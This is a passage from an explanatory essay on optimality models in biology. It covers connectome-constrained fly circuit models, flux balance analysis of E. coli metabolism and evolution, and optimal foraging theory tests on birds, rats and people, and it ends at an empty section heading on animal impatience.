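If nobody has measured the missing properties, a modeller can try to infer them from what the circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, fixed the wiring of a model of the fly's visual system and trained its 734 unknown parameters to detect motion in video. They trained 50 versions and compared them with recordings from real neurons. The task did not always determine what individual neurons do. One type of motion-detecting cell preferred opposite directions in two groups of versions that performed the task almost equally well. *FlyHack* (2026), which tested explanations of how this model works, concludes that the connectome makes rival mechanisms concrete enough to test but does not single one out.

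Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of this ambiguity. They trained one artificial network to imitate another with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. Two such networks can perform the same task with different internal activity (Beiran, van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar, 2024). Recording a small subset of the neurons can be enough to remove the ambiguity, and the theory helps identify which ones to record.

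Researchers have also asked whether the real wiring works better than random wiring. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) found that random networks did better than the fly's network on visual tasks when they had more long-range connections. Among networks with a realistic amount and length of wiring, the fly's did best by a small margin.

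Such comparisons can be unfair to the random networks, because modellers often adjust the unmeasured properties until the real wiring works, then keep the same values for the shuffled wiring (Liu 2026, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*). To show the effect, Liu reversed the direction of every connection in Lappalainen and colleagues' model. This is equivalent to rotating the video by 180 degrees, so the reversed network can do almost as well as the original if its other parameters suit it. With the original's parameters, however, its error was 32% higher. A network with scrambled connections, which should be truly worse, had an error only 7% higher. Shiu and colleagues' test with shuffled connections is open to the same objection, because the shuffled networks kept the synapse strength used for the real one.

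Some conclusions about wiring held up in Liu's fairer tests. The fly has a circuit of neurons that keeps track of which way it is heading, even in the dark. Liu simulated this circuit with 400 combinations of the unmeasured properties. The simulated circuit retained the heading in 42% of them with the real wiring, but never with randomly rewired connections.

In a model of the fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning smells, the real wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons gave an accuracy 0.09 higher than a shuffled version, even when Liu tuned each version separately. This advantage reversed when Liu allowed only settings that agreed with evidence about how excitable the different Kenyon cells are, and the real wiring's accuracy was then 0.09 lower. Imaging suggests that one subtype makes up about 44% of the Kenyon cells that respond to a smell. When that subtype's share in the model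 was close to this value, the model learned adequately in 1 of 120 settings with the real wiring and in about 30% with shuffled wiring. Real flies learn smells well, so Liu concludes that the model, rather than the fly's wiring, is inadequate.

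## Can cells be predicted by assuming that they maximize growth?

A connectome gives a circuit's wiring but not the properties of its neurons. Similarly, biologists know most of the reactions that the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses to turn food into energy and new cell material (its metabolism), but not how fast each enzyme works inside the cell. Many make predictions without knowing these speeds by assuming that natural selection has tuned the reactions so that the cell grows as fast as its food allows. This assumption predicts *E. coli*'s metabolism well on foods to which it is adapted, and it correctly predicted the result of hundreds of generations of evolution on an unfamiliar food. But it often fails for cells that have just lost a gene, and no single version of it fits every condition.

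### Flux balance analysis

The method is called flux balance analysis (a flux is the rate at which a reaction runs). As Orth, Thiele and Palsson (2010) explain in *What is flux balance analysis?*, biologists use it mainly on reconstructions of a cell's whole metabolic network. It solves the problem

maximize v_growth, subject to Sv = 0 and lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

Here v is the list of all fluxes, and S records how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or uses. The condition Sv = 0 therefore means that the cell makes and uses each substance at the same rate. The limits lᵢ and uᵢ restrict each flux, including the uptake of food and oxygen. The model includes growth as one more reaction, which uses up the building blocks of a cell in measured proportions.

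Perfect balance is a mild idealization. Segrè, Vitkup and Church (2002), in *Analysis of optimality in natural and perturbed metabolic networks*, point out that the amounts of these substances settle within seconds, while cells take minutes to change which genes they express. Their model of *E. coli* has 720 fluxes and 436 substances, so the balance conditions leave at least 284 fluxes to be determined by the assumption of maximum growth. That assumption makes it an optimality model, like the models of animal foraging.

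A toy cell shows how the calculation works. It can take in at most 10 units of food and 30 of oxygen. Respiring a unit of food uses 5 units of oxygen and yields 10 units of growth, while fermenting it uses no oxygen and yields 2. If the cell respires r units and ferments f, the problem is to maximize 10r + 2f, subject to r + f ≤ 10 and 5r ≤ 30. Respiration yields more per unit of food, so growth is highest when the cell respires 6 units, which uses all the oxygen, and ferments the other 4. This gives 60 + 8 = 68 units of growth, and the calculation doesn't require any enzyme speeds.

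### Forty days on glycerol

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, tested such a model without adjusting it to their data. For each food, the model gives the ratio of oxygen uptake to food uptake at which a cell grows most per unit of food. In the toy cell this ratio is 5 to 1, because with less oxygen the cell ferments some of the food, and any more oxygen would be wasted. When Ibarra and colleagues grew *E. coli* on malate at various concentrations and temperatures, the measured uptakes fell on the line given by the predicted ratio. On glucose they fell on the line or slightly to the side where the model predicts that cells excrete some acetate, and the cells did excrete acetate.

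On glycerol, the bacteria were far from the line and grew more slowly than the model predicted they could. This strain had presumably never had to compete while living on glycerol alone, so Ibarra and colleagues let it evolve. They repeatedly moved some of the cells to fresh glycerol while the population was still growing at full speed, so that any faster-growing mutants would take over. In 40 days, or about 700 generations, the growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, which cut the doubling time from 3 hours to about 76 minutes and brought the cells close to the predicted optimum. A second population took a slightly different path to nearly the same place, and a third, kept at a higher temperature, also ended up where the model predicted. The first two populations did not improve further over another 300 generations.

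This was a real prediction, since the modellers had calculated the optimum before the cells reached it. But the optimum is only the best use of food taken in at a given rate. On malate, succinate, acetate and glucose, the bacteria were already at or near the optimum, and they still evolved to grow about a fifth faster. They did so by taking in food and oxygen faster, which the model had not predicted.

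For the same reason, a population that stops improving has not necessarily reached the highest possible growth rate. *Cumulative Number of Cell Divisions as a Meaningful Timescale* reports that strains evolved on glycerol levelled off at 0.64 per hour, while strains evolved with a mutation-causing chemical reached 0.74. Large steps were available to these strains. According to *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli*, adaptation to glycerol repeatedly involves mutations in the same few genes, including the gene for glycerol kinase, an enzyme that processes glycerol, and each mutation raises fitness by roughly 30% to 80%.

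### Cells that have just lost a gene

To predict the effect of deleting a gene, a modeller sets the corresponding flux to zero and maximizes growth again. This assumes that the mutant immediately rearranges its whole metabolism in the best possible way, although its ancestors never faced selection without that gene. Segrè and colleagues proposed that a new mutant instead stays as close as it can to its old state. Their method finds the possible set of fluxes x with the smallest distance from the old set w,

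D = √Σ(wᵢ − xᵢ)².

Suppose a mutation prevents the toy cell from respiring more than 3 units of food. The new optimum is to respire 3 and ferment 7, which yields 44. The state nearest to the old one is to respire 3 and keep fermenting 4, which yields 38 and leaves 3 units unused.

Segrè and colleagues compared the fluxes that both methods predicted with the fluxes measured in a strain of *E. coli* that lacks the enzyme pyruvate kinase. The table gives the correlations.

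| Condition | Normal cells, maximum growth | Mutant, maximum growth | Mutant, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose-limited, low | 0.91 | −0.06 | 0.56 |
| Glucose-limited, high | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Nitrogen-limited | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Maximum growth did slightly better in the last condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. A prediction can also match a mutant's fluxes because most of them hardly differ from those of a normal cell. When Segrè and colleagues looked only at the differences between mutant and normal cells, the smallest-change method did better in all three conditions, with correlations of 0.48, 0.74 and 0.49, compared with −0.36, 0.36 and 0.10 for maximum growth.

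That is only one mutant, but the smallest-change model also corrected three of the growth-maximizing model's errors about which genes *E. coli* needs to grow on glucose. For example, a cell without the gene *tpiA* could in theory survive by sending much more material through another pathway. The growth-maximizing model therefore predicted that the cell would live, but real cells without the gene do not grow. In the smallest-change model, the cell makes little use of the other pathway, produces none of the amino acid serine, and stops growing. The choice of model mattered little for most of the 47 deletions that Segrè and colleagues simulated, since the two predicted growth yields differed by less than 5% in 26 of them.

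The effects of combined gene deletions are harder to predict. If losing one gene reduces a yeast cell's fitness to 80% of normal and losing another reduces it to 50%, one would expect losing both to reduce it to 40%. *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding* found that the method missed two thirds of the observed cases in yeast where fitness differs from this kind of expectation.

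*Metabolic gene-deletion strains of Escherichia coli evolve to computationally predicted growth phenotypes* (Fong and Palsson, 2004) found that strains with one metabolic gene deleted increased their growth rates by 87% on average when given time to evolve. The growth-maximizing model correctly predicted the final growth rate in 39 of 50 cases. So the model can correctly predict how fast a mutant's descendants will grow even if it is wrong about the mutant at first.

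The glycerol and deletion experiments suggest that the optimum is a good prediction once selection has had time to work. The experimenters knew what they were selecting for, because moving cells to fresh food during rapid growth rewards fast growth and little else. They also kept the conditions steady for hundreds of generations. In nature, a biologist usually has to guess what selection has rewarded and for how long. These features of the experiments matter for any comparison with the training of AI systems.

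### Which currency?

Growth is only one possible objective. *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli* (Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer, 2007) tested 11, alone and with extra limits such as a cap on oxygen, which made 99 combinations in all. It compared the predictions with fluxes that experimenters had measured under six conditions by feeding *E. coli* labelled carbon and tracing where it went.

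No currency worked best everywhere. When glucose was plentiful and the cells had oxygen or nitrate to respire with, the best was the yield of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, divided by the sum of the squares of all the fluxes. This roughly measures how much energy a cell gets for the enzymes it uses. When food was scarce, that currency was nearly useless without extra limits, and the best ones were the total yield of ATP or of new cell material per unit of glucose. (If glucose uptake is fixed, maximizing new cell material per unit of glucose is the same as maximizing growth.)

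In cells without oxygen or nitrate, all the main currencies did about equally well. Such cells have few options, and some of the measurements were uncertain, so this result is weak evidence about which currency is right. The extra limits could also make a poor currency look good. Maximizing growth reproduced the acetate that cells excrete on plentiful glucose, but under the usual assumptions this required capping oxygen uptake at 5 to 7 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, while the lowest measured limit was about 11.5.

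Picking the best of 11 currencies for each condition is accommodation, as described at the start, and does not predict which currency will fit a new condition. In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012) looked for a single rule. They compared 54 currencies with 44 measured sets of fluxes and found that the best fit combined three of them, a high yield of ATP, a high yield of cell material and a low total flux. A cell can't do best on all three at once, but all 44 measured states were close to efficient compromises, in which none of the three can improve without another getting worse. This rule is weaker than a single currency because it does not determine which compromise a cell will make.

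The cells were also consistently a little short of the best compromises. Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues calculated that a cell at a perfect compromise would have to change its fluxes a great deal when its food changed, while the measured states required smaller changes. They tested this idea in *E. coli* that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. The population had split into two types, one that grew fast on glucose but was slow to switch to acetate, and one that grew more slowly but switched quickly. As predicted, the quick switchers needed smaller flux changes to switch foods. The theory made no prediction about the slow switchers, which needed larger changes than their ancestor had.

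### Fermenting with plenty of oxygen

The toy cell ferments only because it runs short of oxygen. With 50 units of oxygen, it would respire all its food and yield 100. But fast-growing *E. coli* ferments part of its food to acetate even when oxygen is plentiful. Yeast and many cancer cells do something similar, and biologists call this overflow metabolism. It looks wasteful because respiration gets more energy from the same food.

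Basan, Hui and colleagues (2015), in *Overflow metabolism in E. coli results from efficient proteome allocation*, found that on a range of sugars and similar foods, the bacteria start to excrete acetate when their growth rate passes 0.76 per hour, or one doubling every 55 minutes. Above that rate, acetate excretion rises linearly with growth. They attribute this to the amount of protein that cells need. Respiration needs more enzymes than fermentation, which produces the acetate, to supply the same amount of energy, and a fast-growing cell also needs a larger share of its protein for building new cell material. A cell therefore benefits from getting as much energy as possible from each unit of food when food is scarce, and from saving protein when food is plentiful.

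The toy model can include this protein requirement. In this version, oxygen is unlimited, but the cell has only 64 units of protein. Respiring a unit of food ties up 10 units of protein and fermenting it ties up 1, so fermentation needs half as much protein per unit of growth. With 10 units of food, the optimum is again to respire 6 and ferment 4. If the food supply rises to 19, the oxygen-limited cell still respires 6 units, but the protein-limited cell respires only 5 and ferments 14. Basan and colleagues found that respiration also decreased in real cells as they grew faster.

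They also changed the cells in ways that should affect the amount of acetate:

| Change | Predicted effect on acetate |
|---|---|
| Make a large amount of a useless protein | more at a given growth rate, and it appears at slower growth |
| Stop making the proteins for swimming, which are useless in a shaken flask | less |
| Leak energy through the membrane | more |
| Slow down protein production with an antibiotic | rises more steeply with growth rate |

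All four predictions were right. For three of them, Basan and colleagues adjusted one number to fit each line, so the data mainly tested the line's direction and shape. A more distinctive prediction was that a useless protein and an energy leak, which both increase acetate, should have opposite effects on the enzymes for fermentation and respiration. The useless protein should leave the cell with fewer of both, and the leak should make it produce more of both. Protein measurements confirmed this. Basan and colleagues had also inferred from the cells' behaviour that fermentation must yield at least 1.5 times as much energy per unit of protein as respiration, and direct measurement gave about 1.9.

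The explanation also covers glycerol. Ordinary *E. coli* grows on it too slowly to excrete acetate, but three strains with altered glycerol kinase grew faster than 0.76 per hour and excreted about as much as the line predicts. Modellers can now include protein requirements in flux balance analysis. *Modelling overflow metabolism in Escherichia coli with flux balance analysis* (Zeng and Yang, 2019) added a limit with three parameters for these requirements to capture how much acetate different strains produce.

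Biologists still disagree about what the missing limit is. *The common message of constraint-based optimization approaches* argues that overflow in these models results from two limits on growth acting together, as food and oxygen do in the first toy cell and food and protein do in the second. Biologists therefore cannot identify the second limit from acetate alone. One alternative to protein is space inside the cell. *Understanding and mathematical modelling of cellular resource allocation in microorganisms* cites evidence that the density of *E. coli* rises with growth rate up to 0.4 per hour and then stays roughly constant, as if it had reached a maximum. Basan and colleagues reply that cells vary widely in volume while keeping similar densities, so space probably does not limit growth.

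*Overflow metabolism originates from growth optimization and cell heterogeneity* (2025) also considers how much protein each pathway needs, but explains overflow differently. In its model, respiration uses protein more efficiently than fermentation in poor conditions, and fermentation becomes more efficient only in rich ones. Each cell does best with one or the other. Enzymes work at different speeds in different cells, so the cells switch at different points and acetate increases gradually.

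*E. coli* does not perfectly maximize growth even when a model accounts for the protein that growth requires. Hu, Schroeder and Lercher (2023), in *Proteome efficiency of metabolic pathways in Escherichia coli*, estimated the least protein that each pathway needs and compared it with what cells contain. The internal pathways that need the most protein, such as those that build proteins and amino acids, had close to the minimum. But the cells had far more protein than they needed to take in food and run the central reactions that break it down. The surplus slows growth on any one food, though it might help a cell respond quickly when its food changes.

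## What did optimal foraging theory predict, and what did animals do?

Flux balance analysis assumes that a cell grows as fast as its food allows. Optimal foraging theory similarly assumes that natural selection has shaped how animals forage so that they get as much food as possible for the time they spend. Ecologists began to work out the consequences in 1966. Their two best-known models predict which prey an animal will eat and how long it will stay in one place before moving on. Both have usually been right about the direction in which behaviour changes when conditions change, but often wrong about the amount.

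The ideal currency for such a model would be the number of offspring an animal leaves, but it is very hard to measure how that depends on, say, the time a bird spends at each bush. Most models therefore use the net energy gained per unit of time. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, considers this reasonable for animals that drink nectar, which provides little besides energy, but much less reasonable for animals whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins, or for animals that might be eaten while they feed.

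### Which prey are worth eating?

In the diet model, an animal searches for prey, meets them one at a time, and either eats or ignores each one. It cannot search while it is handling prey, which means catching, opening and swallowing it. Suppose that for each second of searching the animal meets λ prey of some type, each of which provides e units of energy and takes h seconds to handle. Each second of searching then brings in λe units and costs an extra λh seconds of handling, so the overall rate of gain is

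R = λe/(1 + λh).

If the animal eats several types, their λe terms are added together on the top and their λh terms on the bottom.

Suppose large prey provide 10 units of energy and take 5 seconds to handle, while small prey provide 4 units and take 4 seconds. An animal that meets 0.1 large prey per second and eats nothing else gains 1/1.5, or about 0.67, units per second. Handling small prey yields 1 unit per second, more than this average, so the animal should eat them too. If it also meets 0.1 small prey per second, eating both types raises its rate to 1.4/1.9, or about 0.74, units per second.

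When large prey are common enough, the animal should ignore small prey, however common the small prey are. If it meets 0.2 large prey per second, eating only those yields exactly 1 unit per second. If it meets more than that, eating small prey as well lowers its yield. At 0.3 large prey per second, for example, large prey alone yield 1.2 units per second. Adding small prey lowers this to 1.17 if the animal meets 0.1 of them per second, and to 1.08 if it meets 1 per second.

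Stephens (1990) lists the general predictions in *Foraging Theory*. Animals should prefer the prey with the most energy per second of handling, and should add other types in that order as the better ones become scarce. Whether a type is worth eating should depend on how common the better types are, but not on how common that type is. Under the zero-one rule, an animal should either always eat a given type when it meets one or never eat it. The model idealizes the animal's knowledge by assuming that it recognizes each prey instantly and already knows all the rates, energies and handling times.

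### Great tits at a conveyor belt

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, gave five captive great tits two types of prey made from mealworms, one more profitable than the other. The prey came past on a moving belt, so the researchers could control how often a bird met each type. When both types were scarce, the birds ate both. When the more profitable type came past more often, they ignored much of the less profitable type, regardless of how often it appeared. This indifference to the abundance of the less profitable type was the model's least obvious prediction, since one might expect a bird to eat more of whatever is plentiful.

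The zero-one rule failed, however. It predicted that the birds would switch in a single step from eating everything to eating only the better prey, but they passed through a stage of partial preference, in which they ate some of the poorer prey and ignored the rest. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds sometimes sampled prey to keep track of what was available. The model assumes that an animal already knows all the rates, so it would have no reason to sample.

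Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the test with the prey in random order. In some earlier experiments the order had not been random, so a bird might have learned what was coming next. The birds ate the more profitable prey 95% of the time. When they met that prey less often than the critical rate, the theory predicted that they would always eat the poorer type too, and in 77% of cases their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from this. When they met the better prey more often than that, they rejected the poorer type often enough to differ statistically from always eating it in 67% of cases, but no bird ever gave it up completely.

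Wild animals also show partial preferences. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* (Watson and Platt, 2008) describes John Goss-Custard's field study of redshanks, wading birds that feed on British estuaries. The redshanks took less of the poorer food where the better food was dense, but the change was gradual.

The failure of the zero-one rule may not count heavily against the model. In the example, an animal that meets 0.25 large prey and 0.1 small prey per second should ignore the small ones, but eating all of them would lower its rate of gain by only 1.5%. Natural selection against mistakes should therefore be weak near the switching point. Stephens adds that the model no longer predicts a sudden switch once a modeller allows an animal's choices to vary at all. For instance, if a bird's estimate of the rate is sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low, its average behaviour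 will change smoothly even if each decision follows the rule.

A different model can predict partial preferences from the start. In Getty and Krebs's *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, the prey are hard to see, so the bird must decide whether to attack something without being sure what it is. The best policy is to attack with a probability between 0 and 1 that depends on how common each type of prey is. When the mixture changed, great tits changed their attack probabilities in the predicted directions, but with a lag. Their behaviour suited the average conditions over a span of hours, reaching back into the previous day, better than it suited current conditions.

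### The marginal value theorem

The other classic model concerns food that comes in patches, such as bushes with berries or flowers with nectar. An animal finds food quickly in a fresh patch and more slowly as it uses the patch up. If it leaves too early, it spends too much time travelling, and if it stays too long, it gets little food for its time. The ecologist Eric Charnov showed in 1976 that the animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the long-run average for the whole habitat, a result he called the marginal value theorem.

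To derive this for a habitat where all patches are alike, let g(t) be the energy gained in t seconds in a patch, and let T be the time it takes to travel to the next one. The long-run average is

g(t)/(T + t).

This is highest where its derivative with respect to t is zero, which gives

g′(t) = g(t)/(T + t).

The left side is the current rate of gain, and the right side is the long-run average.

Suppose that g(t) = 10√t, so that the current rate is 5/√t. The condition becomes 5/√t = 10√t/(T + t), which simplifies to T + t = 2t, or t = T, so the best stay is as long as the journey. If the journey takes 4 seconds, the animal should stay for 4 seconds and collect 20 units, an average of 2.5 units per second over the 8-second cycle. If the journey takes 16 seconds, it should stay for 16 seconds and collect 40 units, an average of 1.25 units per second. Other curves give different stays, but as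 long as the returns in a patch diminish, the best stay is longer when the journey is longer.

If patches differ, the animal should leave each one when its current rate of gain falls to the average for the habitat. If that average is 2.5 units a second, the animal should spend 4 seconds in a patch that yields 10√t units in t seconds, 16 seconds in one that yields twice as much, and 1 second in one that yields half as much.

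Pyke also derives the prediction that animals should spend less time in each patch when the habitat as a whole is richer. The prediction holds for an ordinary patch surrounded by better ones, because the animal's current rate there falls to the higher average sooner. It does not hold if every patch improves by the same proportion. Doubling g(t) in the example doubles both sides of the condition, so the best time to stay still equals the travel time.

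The theorem predicts when an animal should leave a patch, but not how it decides to leave. Stephens warns against assuming that the animal measures its rate of gain and compares it with an average. Much simpler rules might work nearly as well in the right habitat. In *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026) list several proposed rules, such as leaving after a fixed number of items, after a fixed time, or after a spell without finding anything. They also point out that a slime mould, a giant single cell with no neurons, can balance its intake of different nutrients. Behaviour that fits the theorem therefore shows only that an animal acts as if it were maximizing its rate of gain.

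### Staying too long

In an early test published in 1977, Richard Cowie put great tits in an aviary with several equally good patches and varied the time and effort needed to travel between them. The birds stayed longer when travel took longer, as the theorem predicts. Later accounts differ on how closely the lengths of the stays matched the prediction. According to Pyke, the average stays agreed well with it once the calculation allowed for the different amounts of energy used in feeding and travelling. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reports that stays in the same experiment were sometimes too short but more often too long. Both accounts could be right if the average stays were close to the prediction while individual stays varied around it.

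Nonacs reviewed quantitative tests of the theorem on animals ranging from bumblebees to guinea pigs. In 26 studies he could tell whether the animals had stayed too long or left too early:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Matched the prediction | 3 |
| Mostly stayed too long | 19 |
| Mostly left too early | 2 |
| Did both about equally | 2 |

In seven more studies, animals departed from the theorem's predictions without clearly staying in patches too long or leaving too early. For example, tree sparrows spent the same average time in patches of five different qualities, which cannot be the optimal time for all five.

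The errors ranged from small to large. In one of the three successful studies, 11 of 12 starlings stayed for the predicted time. Bluegill sunfish, moving between four equal patches in a pond, stayed between 4% and 157% longer than predicted, depending on the conditions. Male dung flies were one of the two cases of leaving early. Their "patch" was a female and their stay was the time spent mating, which they ended 14% sooner than predicted.

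Animals often vary a great deal from one visit to the next, and researchers can easily mismeasure how fast a patch runs down, but these sources of error should make animals seem to leave too early about as often as too late. If the two were equally likely, only about one such review in 9,000 would show overstaying in at least 19 of the 21 studies with a clear direction. Nonacs did not check the calculations in the original studies, so a mistake common to many of them could also produce a bias. He concludes that the theorem leaves out something important, and suggests predators, hunger and other demands on the animal.

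Overstaying also reduces energy intake fairly little. With a 4-second journey in the example, an animal that stays for 8 seconds instead of 4 overstays by 100% but still gains 2.36 units a second, only 6% less than the best possible. Measuring stays can therefore show a large error where measuring food collected would show a small one.

The theorem has also failed qualitatively. It implies that how long an animal stays in a patch should depend on the average length of its journeys between patches. But when researchers varied the length from trip to trip, starlings and pigeons also responded to the most recent journey, and the starlings stayed longer after a long one.

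### Direction and amount

Reviews that cover both models show the same contrast between direction and amount. Stephens reports that he and John Krebs had tabulated 125 studies and found only 11 unambiguous matches with a quantitative prediction. That count understates the success rate, because about 64% of the studies were not designed to test exact amounts. If all 11 matches came from the roughly 45 studies designed to do so, the success rate was about a quarter.

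Predictions about the direction of an effect did much better. In practically every study, animals stayed longer in a patch when travel took longer, and Stephens knew of only two exceptions. He thought this might be the most general finding from all the modelling of animal behaviour since the late 1960s. The preference for more profitable prey was almost as widespread. Russell Gray, a severe critic of foraging theory, found support for it in over 75% of the relevant studies but dismissed the prediction as trivially obvious. Thomas Schoener replied that it had not been obvious beforehand, since ecologists before 1966 mostly argued about whether animals were selective at all.

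Gray's objection still has some force, because many different models would predict the same directions. John McNamara argued that any model in which animals maximize their rate of gain will predict longer stays after longer journeys. Stephens goes further and accepts that any model in which animals value more food and less time would fit the successful results. He concludes only that animals "tend to choose alternatives that yield more food in less time," which is a much weaker claim than that they maximize their long-run average intake.

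Some experiments contradict that stronger claim. An animal that cares only about its average intake should be indifferent between a steady supply of food and a variable one with the same average. Thomas Caraco offered yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, a choice between a tray with a fixed number of seeds and one where the number varied around the same average. Watson and Platt report that the birds preferred the fixed tray at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C. Animals also tend to prefer food that comes sooner. In a typical experiment Stephens describes, the animal chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later, and the next choice comes after the same total time either way. Taking the small reward therefore yields less food overall, yet animals often take it.

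In 2001 the ecologists Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of the diet model and found that it did well for animals that eat immobile prey but badly for those that hunt mobile prey. Stephens draws a distinction that suggests why. An animal's diet depends on both what it meets and what it then attacks, and the model predicts only the attacks. Seeds and clams have little influence on how often a predator meets them or how often its attacks succeed, but prey that can hide or flee affects both. The contents of a predator's stomach may therefore reflect the prey's behaviour more than the predator's preferences.

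Exact predictions have sometimes succeeded when the modeller knew the animal's limits. Watson and Platt describe Gary Belovsky's study of elk (called moose in North America). Land plants give an elk more energy and take up less room in its gut, but water plants have more of the sodium it needs. Ice covers the water plants in winter, so an elk has to eat a year's supply of sodium in summer. Belovsky calculated the diet that would provide the most energy within these limits, much as flux balance analysis does for a cell. He predicted 18% water plants and 82% land plants, and wild elk ate exactly that. Because land plants are better in every respect except sodium, the best diet includes only enough water plants to meet the sodium requirement. The 18% therefore comes largely from that requirement, and the evidence that elk maximize energy is that they ate no more water plants than they needed.

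### Recent tests on pigeons and people

Researchers are still testing the marginal value theorem, with better measurements than Cowie could make. Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues used six cameras to track pigeons in three dimensions as they fed from two platforms. Each platform had 30 holes, each containing a pea hidden under a slit film. Either both platforms were on the ground, both were raised by 75 cm, or only one was raised. Three of the twelve pigeons showed no interest in the food, which left nine to analyse.

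The birds switched platforms about ten fewer times per session when one was high and the other low, which fits the prediction that harder travel makes leaving less worthwhile. When both platforms were raised, so that every switch required a short flight, a bird was 20% less likely to leave at any given moment than when both were on the ground. With one platform raised, it was 83% less likely to leave the high one. The theorem would also predict longer stays on the low platform, because the same average rate of gain applies to both. On the first visit of a session the birds did stay longer on the low platform, but over all visits the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

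These results support the predicted direction of the effect but do not test its size, because Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues did not calculate how long an optimal bird would have stayed. They also note that their design breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a supply of fresh patches, but with only two patches, a bird keeps returning to ones it has already partly emptied. The raised platform may have attracted the birds because it felt safer. All the birds went through the three arrangements in the same order, so practice could explain some of the differences.

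*Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) compared behaviour with an exact optimum. The 34 participants played a video game in which an astronaut collects coins from four areas with five boxes each. In a rich area, the boxes held 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coins in the order the player opened them, and in a poor area they held 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. In some trials all four areas were rich, and in others two were rich and two were poor, but the players did not know which. A trial lasted 25 or 50 seconds. Moving to another box took about 3.4 seconds within an area and 6.1 seconds between areas.

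The marginal value theorem assumes that foraging goes on indefinitely, so Simonelli and colleagues could not apply it to such short trials. Instead, they searched every possible sequence of moves for the plan that would collect the most coins on average, given each player's own speeds. The players adjusted in sensible directions, opening more boxes in the first area when they had more time and when that area was rich. When the first area was rich, they also stayed there longer if some of the other areas were poor than if all of them were rich.

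In the mixed trials, players opened too few boxes if the first area was rich and too many if it was poor. The best plan was often extreme, such as emptying a rich area in a long trial or opening only one box in a poor area before leaving in a short trial, and the players did something in between. Two of the animal studies in Nonacs's review, one of great tits and one of rats, found the same pattern.

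These errors made little difference in short trials, where the players' totals did not differ significantly from the optimum. In long trials, they collected significantly fewer coins than the optimum. They improved over the 40 trials, partly by moving faster and partly by leaving the first area sooner, but still fell short of the optimum at the end. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the optimal player knew exactly how long every move would take, while real players had to find the boxes.

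The theorem has done worse in other tasks. *FoMo* (Clarke and Hughes, 2026) studies visual foraging, in which people click on many targets scattered across a screen while ignoring other items. It cites a recent review that found the theorem describes this behaviour poorly. The theorem predicts when someone will move on to a new screen, but much of what people do is choose which target to collect next. They vary widely in how they choose. Some sweep across the screen row by row, while others look for the nearest target of the same colour.

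## When animals depart from the optimum, is the model wrong or incomplete?

In most studies that compared the time animals spent in patches with the marginal value theorem's predictions, the animals stayed longer than predicted. The theorem might be wrong about what animals maximize, or it might leave out danger, ignorance or some other limit on what they can do. Experiments have counted against several explanations for particular animals, and no single explanation covers all the cases. Some critics think the search for one is pointless, because a biologist can always find some quantity that the behaviour maximizes.

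### Predators and unfamiliar patches

To see whether predators and hunger could explain the overstaying, Nonacs simulated foragers that could starve or meet a predator, and worked out which behaviour would keep them alive longest. In his model, the chance that a predator catches the forager is 10% in its first time step in a patch. The longer the forager goes without meeting a predator, the less likely it is that one is hiding there, so the risk falls to about 4.5% by the fifth step. Moving carries a 5% risk and takes the forager to a new patch, where the risk is 10% again. The best strategy is therefore usually to stay longer than the theorem predicts.

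In this model, the overall level of danger matters less than whether a forager can reduce it by staying put. Nonacs suggests that desert rodents should use up their patches more thoroughly when avoiding rattlesnakes, which lie in wait, than when avoiding owls, which they escape by hiding. Most earlier studies did not report the danger or how hungry the animals were, so it is hard to check whether predators explain the overstaying they found. Many of the animals were also in laboratories, where nothing was hunting them, although they may have kept habits that suit the wild.

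*Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2021) models a forager that does not know how good its patch is and has to judge by how often it finds food. Suppose that rich patches yield two items a minute and poor ones yield one, that the two kinds are equally common, and that neither runs down noticeably. Each item the forager finds doubles the odds that the patch is rich, and each minute that passes multiplies those odds by about 0.37 (1/e). In a poor patch, the odds take an average of about 7.5 minutes to fall from even to 1 to 10, so even an ideal forager wastes time there. When patches do run down, the ideal forager stays too long in poor ones and leaves rich ones too early, as did the people who played the astronaut game.

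But this kind of uncertainty cannot explain animals that overstay everywhere. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) trained eight rats to press a lever for sugar water. Each press yielded less than the last, and a rat could poke its nose into a hole to get a fresh lever after a delay. The rats overstayed by 3.4 presses on average, in poor, medium and rich patches alike. They also overstayed when all the patches were identical.

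In another experiment, described in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, the rats' first visits were close to the optimal length or shorter, but they overstayed more and more as the session went on. If the rats had only been learning about their patches, their timing should have improved. One possible reason they overstayed more is that food became worth less to them as they filled up. Davidson and El Hady (2019), in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, showed that this would lengthen stays when food is plentiful.

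### Are the animals impatient?

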